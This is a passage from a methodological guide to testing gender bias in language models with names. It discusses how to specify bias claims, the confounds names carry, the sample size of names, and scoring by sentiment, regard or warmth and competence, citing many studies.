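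The usual **comparison** is with male names, but a gap between two groups doesn't show which group the model treats unusually. Suppose female names average 0.50 and male names 0.62, a gap of −0.12. If gender-neutral names average 0.61, the model seems to be scoring female names unusually low. If they average 0.51, it seems to be scoring male names unusually high. Comparing only female and male names also leaves out non-binary people. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that most gender tests covered only two genders, and that over half of those included no mention of other genders.

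If any non-zero gap counts as bias, nearly every model will be biased, since two averages are almost never identical. The claim about female names has a direction, and a positive gap is evidence against it. Researchers may care about gaps in both directions, but they needn't treat them as equally serious. *Some Myths About Bias* (Calado, 2025) criticises methods that treat men and women as two symmetrical halves whose scores should balance, because the symmetry hides the difference in power between them. If a gap of −0.05 is to count as worse than a gap of +0.05, the researcher should write the reason into the specification before seeing the results.

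The bias might be an association inside the model, a pattern in the text it generates, or a decision someone makes with its help. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that 68% of the tests they reviewed examined only the general language model, before anyone had built it into a product. At the time, they knew of no study showing a clear relationship between a model's behaviour at that stage and its behaviour in a text-generating application.

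The right tone depends on the context of use. A gloomy tone may be wrong for a children's story but suit a summary of a murder trial. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that requiring positive text, whoever the subject is, could be appropriate for a poetry generator or for material aimed at children. A bank's chatbot needs a different standard for tone.

A specification should state the harm and the steps by which the model's output leads to it, because any of those steps may not happen. For example, a lukewarm appraisal written by a model may do a lot of harm to a woman's career if her manager signs it unread and a promotion committee relies on it, but it does none if her manager rewrites it.

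The table shows a weak and a strong specification of the claim about female names. The strong one is for an imaginary company whose managers use a chatbot to write annual appraisals.

| Part | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Language models are biased against women because they attach negative sentiment to female names | Given the same notes from a manager, the chatbot describes an employee's work more negatively when the employee has a female name |
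| Who is affected | Women | The employee, who doesn't use the chatbot and may not know that her manager does |
| Compared with whom | Men, presumably | Employees with male names and identical notes, with gender-neutral names as a second comparison |
| Direction | Negative | Worse for women; a gap in their favour counts against the claim |
| Where it sits | Somewhere in the model | The draft that the manager receives |
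| Context of use | None given | Annual appraisals in English at this company |
| Desired outcome | None given | The same notes produce the same assessment of the work, and no draft demeans anyone |
| Harm | Perpetuates bias | The promotion committee relies on the drafts and passes over women; the employee reads a belittling account of her work |

The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because supporters and critics can both cite the mixed results on politicians' names. The strong version could prove false, and the company would know which drafts to collect to test it. But it covers only one product in one company, and finding no bias there would be little evidence of what the same model does in a children's story.

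The desired outcome in the strong version is also broader than its claim. The chatbot might praise Claire for being helpful and Daniel for bringing in clients. The claim about negative sentiment would be false because both drafts are positive, but they would still assess the two people's work differently. A company concerned about this difference would need to score something other than sentiment, which is often a poor measure of attitudes toward a person.

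### What researchers write down

Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, available up to May 2020. They recorded what harm, if any, each paper gave as its motivation, and what its technique measured or tried to reduce. In 16% of the papers, the motivation was vague or missing. Another 32% gave no apparent moral reason for concern and often cited the system's performance instead.

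Papers often addressed different harms from the ones that motivated them. Thirty cited allocative harm, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Authors would write about stereotypes, add that these might affect the filtering of job applications, and then measure only the stereotypes. Blodgett and colleagues object that this treats representational harm as worth studying only because it might affect allocation, when it is harmful in its own right. They ask researchers to explain which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. They also ask researchers to draw on work outside computing about language and social hierarchy, and to involve the people the systems affect.

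The Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing made part of this advice a rule. In 2020 it required every paper to include a bias statement, an explicit account of the harm and of the values behind calling it one. A reviewer with a background in the humanities or social sciences commented on each statement. The organisers' guidance, *How to Write a Bias Statement* (Hardmeier, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2021), gives as a bad example a warning that biased word representations may lead to biased systems and social injustice. One of its good examples identifies both a behaviour and a harm: software for working out whom a pronoun refers to treats gender as fixed and binary, which erases or excludes non-binary and transgender people.

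Hardmeier and colleagues also reproduce a full bias statement from a paper on gender and occupations. The statement includes the belief that breaking the link between gender and occupation inside a model would help systems counteract existing inequality. A reader who wants models to reflect real employment figures can see exactly which belief they disagree with. The workshop still uses bias statements, and Calado's paper from the 2025 edition opens with one.

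The rule applied to one workshop, and the wider field has been slower to change. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reviewed 90 tests from papers published after the widely cited survey by Blodgett and colleagues, so they expected better. They still found the bias unclear in 11% of the tests and, to their greater surprise, the desired outcome unclear in 22%.

Their review is also directly relevant to the claim about female names. Of the tests, 23 (26%) measured bias by whether text that mentioned a marginalised group had lower sentiment than text that didn't. The papers rarely examined whether low sentiment was connected to harm. They usually didn't state a desired outcome either, although many tests implied that a good model would give every group the same score.

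*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reports a much worse figure. Of 189 papers from ten years of research, 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. The two reviews covered different papers, but they probably also applied different standards. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues sorted tests into broad types such as stereotyping, and describe their judgements as generous. A paper could presumably meet their standard by making clear that it studied stereotypes, but fail Ghosh and Wilson's because it never explained what made a stereotype a bias. Gender was the subject of 151 of the 189 papers, so the problem isn't confined to neglected topics.

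### Whether to keep the word "bias"

Given this record, some researchers would rather study something better defined than bias, such as stereotyping or the harm a system does in use. Blodgett and colleagues still use the word, but they put it in quotation marks throughout their paper.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, show what a more precise vocabulary might look like. Speech act theory separates what a speaker does in saying something, such as insulting or promising, from the effect on other people. Corvi and colleagues treat a language model's behaviour as the act and the harm as its effect in the world, and they list in detail the kinds of act that cause representational harm. On this view, a researcher who counts sentences about Claire making the coffee has measured the act but not its effect on readers.

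Ghosh and Wilson distinguish bias from harm differently. They define bias as a leaning, which no dataset or model can be free of, and argue that researchers should worry about harm. Calado similarly criticizes tests that reduce every association to one score. A link between femininity and motherhood, for example, may be a stereotype without being an insult. In one study Calado discusses, names that appeared rarely in the training text got more negative scores, so apparent hostility to a group may have come from how rarely its names appeared.

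Van der Wal and colleagues defend the broader concept. They concede that harm and fairness can be defined only where a system interacts with its users and society, and that some differences are desirable. A program that detects heart conditions, for example, should take a patient's sex into account. But a general-purpose model has unlimited uses, so nobody can test them all. If researchers can find the internal cause of bad behaviour in one use, they may be able to anticipate it in another. To find that cause, they need measures of bias inside the model. Van der Wal and colleagues argue that researchers don't need to agree on a definition of bias first, just as psychologists make progress on intelligence without an agreed definition. But each researcher must be very explicit about what they assume bias to be.

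Naming specific harms works well for the appraisal chatbot, because the company knows what could go wrong and who would be harmed. The word "bias" adds nothing to the strong column of the table. Naming harms works less well for a developer who is about to release a model and doesn't know who will use it for appraisals. A narrower word also needs a definition. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that some papers used "stereotype" for any common belief about a group, while others used it only for negative beliefs. The line about Claire and the coffee is a stereotype in the first sense but arguably not in the second.

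Psychologists can study intelligence without defining it partly because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests have something in common. The case for treating bias the same way is weaker. Van der Wal and colleagues themselves report little or no evidence that some bias measures agree with other measures or with harm in use. They also leave open whether gender bias in a model has one cause or several. The results on women give some reason to suspect several: Llama models judged women more leniently in Reddit conflicts but tended to rate research papers higher under male names. A single "gender bias" score that averaged these results would not describe either one.

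Van der Wal and colleagues are right that research can begin without an agreed definition of bias, but researchers still have to name a harm before drawing a conclusion. A developer could find that a model represents female names as closer to negative words, call this a bias, and treat it as a possible cause of problems in appraisals. To claim that the model is unfair to women in appraisals, the developer would also have to examine appraisals.

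## Choose names that stand for gender

The appraisal company's specification compares employees with female names to employees with male names. Suppose the company chooses Claire and Daniel. One name may be more common, more typical of an older generation, or shared with a more famous person. Any of these differences, rather than gender, could cause a sentiment gap between the two.

### What else a name conveys

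A first name can suggest race, age, class, religion and nationality as well as gender, so a list of names can bring any of these into a test of gender bias. In the US, replacing Greg with Lakisha changes a person's apparent race as well as their gender. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) note in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that Kevin has lower-class associations in Germany. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) uses names to test for bias about nationality. The gender of a name also depends on the country. Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany.

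Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ImplicitBBQ* that names don't consistently signal age or class. Names are therefore a poor way to test for age bias, but even a weak age signal can distort a test for gender bias. If the female names on a list are mostly old-fashioned and the male ones are current, the sentiment gap between them will reflect age as well as gender.

Models can also associate a name with a famous person who has it. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) found that the largest version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a 71% probability of following the single word "Donald". The probability was still 34% when the prompt introduced Donald as the writer's best friend. The researchers then had several models write 50 continuations of "Donald is a", did the same for other names, and scored how negative the texts were. For the largest GPT-2, the average over all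 names was 0.33, but Donald scored 0.55 and Hillary 0.49. Alice scored 0.62, for no obvious reason. A list with Hillary on the female side and no Donald on the male side could produce a sentiment gap that has little to do with other women.

Later work examined how models split names into tokens. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) put 686 names into multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded which wrong answers the model chose. In BERT, the pattern of errors usually differed between male and female names even when race and the number of tokens were the same. It also differed between one-token and multi-token names of the same race and gender. The results for two other models, including GPT-2, were similar but weaker.

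Male names are more likely than female names to be single tokens. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for a model, may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked 7,469 fairly common US names in 12 tokenizers. They found that 49.8% of the male names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of the female names. After accounting for name frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were still 3.4 times as high for male names.

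To test whether splitting matters inside a model, Nayeem and Rafiei paired whole names with split names of the same race and gender and of similar frequency and length. Partway through the models' calculations, whole names made words such as "excellent" more probable in prompts about fellowships, but they made words such as "worried" and "ill" more probable in medical prompts. By the end of the calculations, the fellowship effect had shrunk and the effects in hiring and medical prompts had reversed. Splitting therefore seems to matter, but we can't assume that it pushes the sentiment of the finished text in a particular direction.

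### How models represent the gender of a name

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) uses these vectors to measure how female a name is in a model's representation. It takes nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", finds the direction in which the words in a pair typically differ, and measures how far each of 470 names lies in that direction.

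The models represent the gender of a name as a matter of degree. Names with a larger share of female bearers in US records lay further towards the female end, with a correlation of 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 in Mistral-7B. When the researchers asked the models directly whether a name was male or female, the answers correlated more strongly with the records, at 0.87 and 0.91 respectively.

The gender a model associates with a name also depends on the rest of the sentence. For example, a model associates Jody more strongly with women when Jody is a nurse than when Jody is a comedian. Ambiguous names shifted most, while in three of the four models, strongly male or female names mostly kept their gender whatever the occupation. Strongly gendered names are therefore safer for a test that uses many different contexts, but such a test will reveal little about people with ambiguous names.

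The researchers also put all 470 names into the same biographies and asked the four models for each person's occupation, using over 12 million prompts. Llama recognised dietitians more often when the name was more female (a correlation of 0.68) and pastors less often (−0.55). For a pastor who had written books of daily devotions for sports fans, Llama answered "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan, and "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Margarete.

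The position of a name's vector only partly explained these errors. In Llama, for example, it did not explain the bias in predictions for nurses and journalists. A researcher can still use a model's internal representation to check that the model represents a name as female.

### Which names models prefer

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) gave models a sentence with a blank and two first names, and asked which name fitted best. They collected 300,000 answers. The abstract mentions six models, but the paper gives results for five, all small enough to run locally.

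The order of the names influenced the answer most. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the name listed first were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the second. Gender had the second-largest influence, and all five models were less likely to choose stereotypically male names. The models also tended to prefer popular names. Four of the five preferred names that were more common in the 1980s than in the 2010s, and three preferred white names.

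The results depended heavily on the sentence. Models chose female names more often for "Recently got in a fight with a spouse" than for the average sentence, even though it describes a negative event. Some of the preference for older names may also come from the choice of sentences, because several were about adults who could plausibly have a name from the 1980s, such as someone going to a 20th high school reunion. The preferences show that a list whose male and female names differ in age, popularity or race can produce a gap for reasons other than gender. They don't show that models associate women or older people with more positive sentiment.

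Bhetwal and colleagues found no clear effect of the number of tokens when the task was to choose a name for a sentence. The token studies used different tasks, so this result doesn't contradict them, but it is a reason to check the effect in the task at hand.

### The case against treating names as gender

Gautam and colleagues object to using names to infer who people are. They cite a comparison of name-based tools' results with the gender and race that nearly 20,000 authors reported for themselves. The overall error rate ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. Tools that recognise only two genders are wrong about almost every non-binary person. Excluding ambiguous names doesn't solve the problem, because it changes which people the study covers.

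Gautam and colleagues call it only "marginally acceptable" to draw conclusions about gender bias from imaginary people whom researchers assume to be female. Such a test misclassifies no real person, but they say it reinforces the belief that names reveal gender. They do not object to studying what models associate with names, such as whether a model links "Marius" with "he".

A name can still trigger harm whatever the gender of the person who has it. In a 2004 field experiment that Nayeem and Rafiei describe, US employers called back applicants with white-sounding names about 50% more often than comparable applicants with Black-sounding names. The employers were reacting to names on paper, and the appraisal chatbot is in the same position because it sees the name in the manager's notes and not the employee. If it writes worse appraisals for people called Andrea, an Italian man with that name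 will get a worse appraisal too.

Chatbots also receive users' names through email signatures, CVs and stored memory. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) examined how six OpenAI models responded to users of two genders and four races across 66 kinds of task. It used real conversations, so the risk it studied is not limited to invented sentences.

Both sides can be right if the specification defines what the names stand for. A name test can support the claim that a model writes more negatively after names that readers take to be female, but not the same claim about women in general, a group that includes women called Alex and women whose names come from traditions the list leaves out.

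### Names, pronouns and explicit labels

Researchers can also signal gender with a pronoun or a label such as "a woman", and the choice can change the result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. The right advice never depended on the user's race or gender. The prompts signalled gender through a stored name, an explicit label or an earlier conversation. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals led to clearly opposite conclusions about which gender the model favoured.

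Three lists of names that had few names in common changed the models' advice in almost the same way, with correlations of about 0.99. This agreement may largely reflect the effect of mentioning any name at all, because Black and white names also changed the advice in almost the same way. It therefore may not show that the choice of list hardly matters.

Labels often produce larger differences than names. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six signals in seven models and found more bias with highly explicit ones, which are also less common in real conversations. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports less net bias in most models when names replaced explicit labels. In one example from the first paper, however, Gemma 3 answered "no" to a health question whether the prompt described the user as a woman or a man, but when the prompt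 gave a name instead, it answered "no" for a female name and "yes" for a male one.

An explicit prompt can also hide bias by making the test obvious. According to *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), models used "they" more and "he" less when the prompt drew attention to gender. Labels also have connotations. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues criticise a test that used "schoolgirl" to represent gender, because the word has pornographic associations. In 71% of the tests they reviewed, researchers gave no reason for their choice of terms, and in 20% they didn't list the terms.

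Pronouns indicate gender without also suggesting race or age. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, on the same 120 CVs with gendered names and with neutral names followed by pronouns, such as "(she/her)". With either signal, the models generally rated women as more qualified but offered them less pay. But in two models, the pay difference was about twice as large with pronouns as with names. A researcher who used only names would have got the direction of the pay difference right but might have underestimated its size.

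| Signal | Specification it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| First name | The model learns about someone through their name, as in an appraisal, a job application or a chatbot's stored memory | Also conveys race, age, class and fame |
| Neutral name with a pronoun | A text should stay the same when only the person's gender changes, as in a story or a reference letter | Few names are neutral, and "he" and "she" don't cover everyone |
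| Explicit label | The text is about women as a group, or users state their own gender | Can make the test obvious, and the wording may carry its own associations |

A claim about female names has to be tested with names, but a pronoun test is a useful check. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* makes one comparison that changes the name and pronoun together, and another that keeps a neutral name and changes only the pronoun. If a gap appears only when the name changes, the cause may be something about the name other than gender.

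### Making the list

The specification determines where the names should come from. For the appraisal chatbot, the best source is the names of the company's employees, or of people like them. The researcher should draw dozens of names per gender at random from that source before seeing any results. Names chosen by hand tend to be the ones that come to mind most easily, and those may be unusual in other ways.

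The researcher then needs to match each female name with a male name of similar frequency, age and racial association. US Social Security records list names by sex and year of birth, and voter records in some states include race. Weeber and colleagues used a name to represent a group only if at least 90% of the registered voters with that name belonged to it. The researcher can also give the model each name alone and remove any that it reliably completes with a famous surname.

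Whether to match names on the number of tokens is harder to decide. If the question is whether gender itself affects the text, the researcher should match them. If the company instead wants to know whether employees with female names get worse appraisals, matching could hide part of the harm, because the chatbot may treat names split into several tokens worse, and more female names may be split. An and Rudinger similarly argue that tracing unequal treatment to tokens wouldn't make it fair. The company could report the gap both with and without matching. It would have to repeat the matching for each model because tokenizers differ. For example, "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two in GPT-2.

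The next step is to check that the names suggest the intended gender. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) asked four models whether each name on its lists was a man's or a woman's, and they were right 98–100% of the time. This shows the models could identify the gender when asked, but it doesn't show that they used it in other tasks.

Human readers should also check the names, since the claim is about names that readers take to be female. Vedula and colleagues offer a good procedure, although they tested descriptions such as "has a beard" instead of names. They let people answer in their own words or say that a description was neutral or unfamiliar, and kept only the 60 of 140 descriptions on which people largely agreed.

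### How many names are enough

The last step is to treat names as a random factor, that is, as a sample from a larger population of names. The uncertainty in the result then includes the variation that comes from using these names and not others. Without this step, a researcher can become almost certain of a gap that would disappear with a different list.

Let $n$ be the number of names per gender and $m$ the number of continuations per name. Write $\sigma_u$ for the standard deviation between names, meaning how much their true average scores differ within a gender, and $\sigma_e$ for the standard deviation between continuations for the same name. The standard error of the gap, which is its typical error from chance, is

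$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}\right)}.$$

Consider an invented test with 17 names per gender, the number that Huang and colleagues used, and 10,000 continuations per name. The standard deviation is 0.06 between names and 0.3 between continuations. With so many continuations, the second term is negligible, and the standard error is about

$$0.06 \times \sqrt{2/17} = 0.021.$$

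A gap of 0.02 is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. But a researcher who ignored the names and treated the 170,000 continuations per gender as independent would calculate

$$0.3 \times \sqrt{2/170{,}000} = 0.001.$$

The same gap would now look like 19 standard errors, but that shows only that these 17 female names scored differently from these 17 male names, not that female names in general score differently from male ones.

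The test would need 72 names per gender for a gap of 0.02 to reach two standard errors. Adding continuations instead wouldn't be enough, because even an infinite number would leave the standard error at 0.021. With only five names per group, the number Weeber and colleagues used, the standard error in this example would be 0.038.

A standard deviation of 0.06 between names is realistic, at least for older models. In the study by Shwartz and colleagues, the standard deviation of the names' average negativity scores was between 0.05 and 0.08, depending on the model. Some of that variation was due to chance, because each average came from only 50 texts. If individual texts varied as much as in the example, removing the chance variation would reduce the standard deviation for the largest GPT-2 from 0.077 to about 0.064. Names may differ less in newer models, so researchers should estimate the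 spread from their own data.

The simplest analysis is to calculate one average per name and compare the 17 female averages with the 17 male ones. If the names are in matched pairs, the researcher can instead subtract within each pair and measure how much the 17 differences vary. This is more precise when the matching works. If the averages within pairs had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall from 0.021 to 0.015.

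## Choose what to score: sentiment, regard or stereotype content

A name test produces thousands of short texts, which the researcher must score before comparing them. Sentiment is a popular choice because ready-made software can score them all quickly, but it suits only some specifications of bias.

### What a sentiment score leaves out

Some sentiment classifiers, such as VADER, look up words in a list of positive and negative terms and apply a few rules about grammar. Others are neural networks trained on labelled examples. With either kind, a researcher can score a long text by marking each sentence +1 or −1 and taking the average. A ten-sentence story with seven positive sentences and three negative ones scores (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, whether the negative sentences describe a storm or call Claire incompetent.

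The score therefore mixes the events of the story, the mood of everyone in it and the attitude towards the main character. It can also miss what readers infer from their knowledge of the world. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) ran two popular sentiment analysers on a sentence about someone who had worked as a pimp for 15 years, and both rated it neutral.

### Regard

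Sheng and colleagues proposed scoring regard instead, which is how favourably a text makes a particular person or group appear. A text can score positive on one measure and negative on the other. A sentence saying that a man known for his kindness died alone has negative sentiment but shows positive regard for him. The reverse is true of a sentence saying that a pimp has a happy friend, where the sentiment is positive but the regard for the pimp is negative.

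To see how often the scores differ, the researchers wrote ten prompts, five about how others see a person ("was known for") and five about the person's job ("worked as"). Each prompt began with one of six groups, such as "The woman" or "The man". Two language models, one of them a small version of GPT-2, continued the prompts.

The researchers selected 360 of the results and replaced each mention of the group with "XYZ", so that the raters' own attitudes to women or men wouldn't affect the ratings. Three people rated each sample for sentiment and regard. They agreed about as well on regard as on sentiment, which suggests that regard is no harder to judge. The researchers kept the 302 samples that had a clear majority rating of positive, neutral or negative.

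The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Comparison | Respect prompts | Occupation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment and human regard | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| VADER and human sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| VADER and human regard | 0.69 | 0.54 |

For the respect prompts, human ratings of sentiment closely matched human ratings of regard. These texts are full of adjectives, and an adjective such as "brilliant" conveys both positive sentiment and high regard for the person. Text about jobs usually has more neutral wording, but readers think much better of some jobs than of others.

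The bottom row combines two problems. Sentiment is a different concept from regard, and VADER measures sentiment imperfectly. If the two errors were unrelated, the correlation for occupation prompts would be roughly 0.70 × 0.71 = 0.50, close to the actual 0.54. A better sentiment classifier would fix only the second problem.

Even these figures may overstate the agreement between the two scores. For each prompt and group, the researchers picked three samples that VADER had scored as positive and three that it had scored as negative. Ordinary output contains more neutral text, where the two scores probably agree less.

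The researchers then trained a regard classifier on 212 of the samples. It matched the human rating in just under 80% of the 30 samples set aside for the final test, over 20 percentage points better than the sentiment software. With so few test samples, the true figure could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%.

Finally, they scored 500 GPT-2 continuations for each group and type of prompt. GPT-2 was more negative about men in the respect prompts and more negative about women in the occupation prompts, where the word "prostitute" appeared often. Which gender GPT-2 appears to be biased against therefore depends on the type of prompt used.

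In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) applied a later version of the classifier to stories by OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes a copy from each stage of training. Each prompt gave an imaginary worker's occupation and education and, in one part of the study, their gender.

In that part, the earliest version of the model, before any training as an assistant, wrote stories with regard 0.20 standard deviations higher for women than for men. The difference in sentiment was only 0.04 and not statistically significant, so the choice of score determined whether there was a finding. Later training lowered both scores for both genders, but less for women.

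Education made a bigger difference than gender. Stories about people with a university degree scored 0.48 standard deviations higher for sentiment and 0.54 higher for regard. Occupation made the biggest difference. Stories about teachers scored 2.15 standard deviations higher for regard than stories about mechanics.

Regard is meant to reflect how society sees a person, so it can pick up snobbery about jobs as well as sexism. The stories may have described mechanics less admiringly, or the classifier may give lower scores for the word "mechanic" itself. Changing only the job title in a finished story and scoring it again would help to distinguish between these explanations.

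This matters for a name test because teachers and nurses, two of the occupations with the highest regard in the study, are stereotypically female. If a model makes Claire a teacher and Daniel a mechanic, the regard gap will probably favour Claire. The model would then score well for women because it followed a stereotype.

### Stereotypes that sound like praise

In 2002, the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed the stereotype content model, which holds that people judge one another mainly on two dimensions. Warmth is whether someone seems friendly and well-intentioned, and competence is whether they seem able to act on their intentions. A stereotype can be flattering on one dimension and insulting on the other.

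Suppose a model describes Claire and Daniel, and each description is scored for warmth and competence on a scale from −3 to +3. Claire's description scores +2 for warmth and 0 for competence, while Daniel's scores 0 for warmth and +2 for competence. Both average +1, so a sentiment classifier might well rate them equally, even though a promotion committee would probably judge them differently.

*Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) presents a dataset for scoring these dimensions directly. It pairs each of 1,633 English sentences, mostly from social media, with a person or group it mentions, such as Hillary Clinton or women. Four to seven people rated each pair for competence and for two components of warmth, trust and sociability. A post that called Clinton a conniving liar and a cheat scored −3 for trust and sociability but +1 for competence,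 because conniving implies some ability.

Where sentiment ratings were also available, they correlated at 0.73 with sociability, 0.72 with trust and 0.61 with competence. Sentiment is therefore a better proxy for warmth than for competence, which makes it less suited to detecting whether models portray women as nice but less able. Some of the difference in correlation may be noise, because the raters agreed least about competence.

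Model output shows the same kind of stereotype. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) analyses the nouns, adjectives and verbs in generated stories and links them to warmth or competence. The stories emphasised warmth for women, with phrases about healing others, and competence for men.

The recipient of a text can also prompt this difference. In an example from *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Llama 3.3 wrote a message asking a sibling to learn a language with the user. Both versions were cheerful, but the one for a brother was about careers and new skills, while the one for a sister was about quality time together.

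A warm stereotype or favourable judgement of women, as in the "women are wonderful" effect, is benevolent sexism only if it also treats them as dependent or limits their role. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) uses the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske's distinction between hostile and benevolent sexism. Hostile sexism demeans women and treats them as wanting control over men. Benevolent sexism has a positive tone but still implies that women are inferior, because it treats them as dependent on men's protection.

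A scoring guide in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) has separate labels for hostile and benevolent sexism, so a speech can receive both. Each label requires at least one specific subtype. The benevolent subtypes are the beliefs that men should protect women or decide for them, that women are especially pure or tender, and that men are incomplete without women. To be labelled benevolent, a speech must attribute admired traits to women as a class and use those traits to justify restricting women's roles.

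By that standard, "Claire is too gentle for budget meetings, as women are" is benevolent sexism. The line in which Claire makes coffee for the men and they thank her warmly is not, because it makes no claim about women in general. Stories about individuals will often fall outside a definition written for political speeches. To detect the kind of bias the coffee line may reflect, a researcher would have to count how often a model gives such tasks to women and to men, since a single sentence can't show the difference.

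Asking a model whether it agrees with sexist statements is a poor substitute for scoring what it writes. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models a standard questionnaire about sexism and compared the results with reference letters that the models wrote. Models with lower sexism scores tended to write letters with more stereotyped language. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score but described a female candidate as having a "warm and generous spirit".

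### The reference-letter study

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) developed a method for analysing reference letters in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*. In their first test, they gave ChatGPT only a few details, such as a name, gender, age and occupation. In the example that gave the paper its title, ChatGPT described both people positively, Kelly as a "well-liked member" of the academic community and Joseph as a "natural leader".

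The main test was closer to how people use a chatbot. The researchers took biographies from Wikipedia and changed the names and genders, so that a woman and a man had the same career. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 usable letters from these biographies, and Alpaca, a small open model, wrote 4,228. Classifiers then measured the share of sentences in each letter that were formal, positive or agentic. In this study, the opposite of agentic language is communal language, which is about helping others and getting on with them.

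The researchers report t statistics, which divide the difference between two averages by its standard error. A t statistic grows with the number of letters, so the table also gives each approximate difference in standard deviations, assuming that half the letters were about women. The letters about men scored higher in every case.

| Model | Score | t statistic | Approximate difference in standard deviations |
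|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Positive sentences | 5.93 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT | Agentic sentences | 10.47 | 0.27 |
| Alpaca | Positive sentences | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| Alpaca | Agentic sentences | 8.42 | 0.26 |

Measuring only sentiment would have shown a clear bias in ChatGPT and almost none in Alpaca, yet the gender gap in agentic language was about the same in both models. A sentiment score can therefore detect bias in letters like these, but a small sentiment gap doesn't show that a model is unbiased.

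Both models also invented sentences about women that the biographies didn't support, and these were less agentic than the letters as a whole. This suggests checking what the appraisal chatbot adds to the manager's notes as well as how it rephrases them.

Both models are old now. ChatGPT generated the agency classifier's training examples, so the classifier may have learned ChatGPT's version of agentic language. Such a classifier could also learn to treat the word "she" as a sign of communal language, in which case it would find a gap between two letters that differ only in their pronouns.

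### Classifiers and model judges can be biased

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested whether sentiment scores changed when only the person in a sentence changed. They wrote 8,640 simple sentences, some with first names and others with phrases such as "my daughter" and "my son". An unbiased system should give "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" the same score as the version about "my dad".

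Teams in a competition to measure emotion in tweets received the sentences without knowing their purpose. Fifty teams made 219 submissions across five tasks. In the four tasks about particular emotions, about 75% of the submissions consistently gave higher scores to sentences about one gender. In the fifth task, on sentiment, 86% did. Of the 36 sentiment submissions, 22 gave more positive scores to sentences about women, nine gave more positive scores to sentences about men, and five showed no significant difference.

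Most of the submissions with no significant gender difference did poorly on the actual tweets, so high accuracy did not mean a submission was free of gender bias. Race also affected the scores, with 29 of the 36 sentiment submissions rating sentences with European American names as more positive than those with African American names. A list of names that differ in race as well as gender can therefore distort the sentiment scores even if the language model ignores race.

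The average gender differences were no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although one pair of sentences differed by 0.34. An average of 0.03 sounds small, but the gap that a name test is trying to detect may be no larger. Suppose that a classifier adds $b_F$ to the score of any text with a female name and $b_M$ to the score of any text with a male name. Then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{gap in the writing} + (b_F - b_M).$$

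If a model's writing is 0.02 more negative after female names than after male names, and the classifier scores the same text 0.02 higher when the name is female, the measured gap is zero. Scoring more continuations won't help, because the classifier makes the same error every time.

The systems in that competition are long out of date, and many researchers now use a language model as a judge to score texts. The evidence on these judges is mixed. Elbouanani and colleagues used language models as sentiment classifiers to rate sentences containing invented politicians' names. The models slightly favored female names, which is a bias in the measuring instrument and runs in the same direction as the bias in most of the 2018 sentiment submissions.

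*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* swapped the gender of the people in six profiles and found that the average rating was almost unchanged. This doesn't rule out gender bias, because both the original and swapped sets had equal numbers of women and men. A judge that gave every woman an extra half point would have produced the same average for both.

The study's other test avoids this problem. Fourteen models rated how likeable Alex Wilson was, based on a profile in which only the pronouns changed. The average rating was 5.39 out of 7 with "he", 5.28 with "she" and 5.32 with "they", and the differences were not statistically significant. This is evidence against a large bias in how likeable the models find women, but a test with one profile can't rule out a small bias or one that depends on the description.

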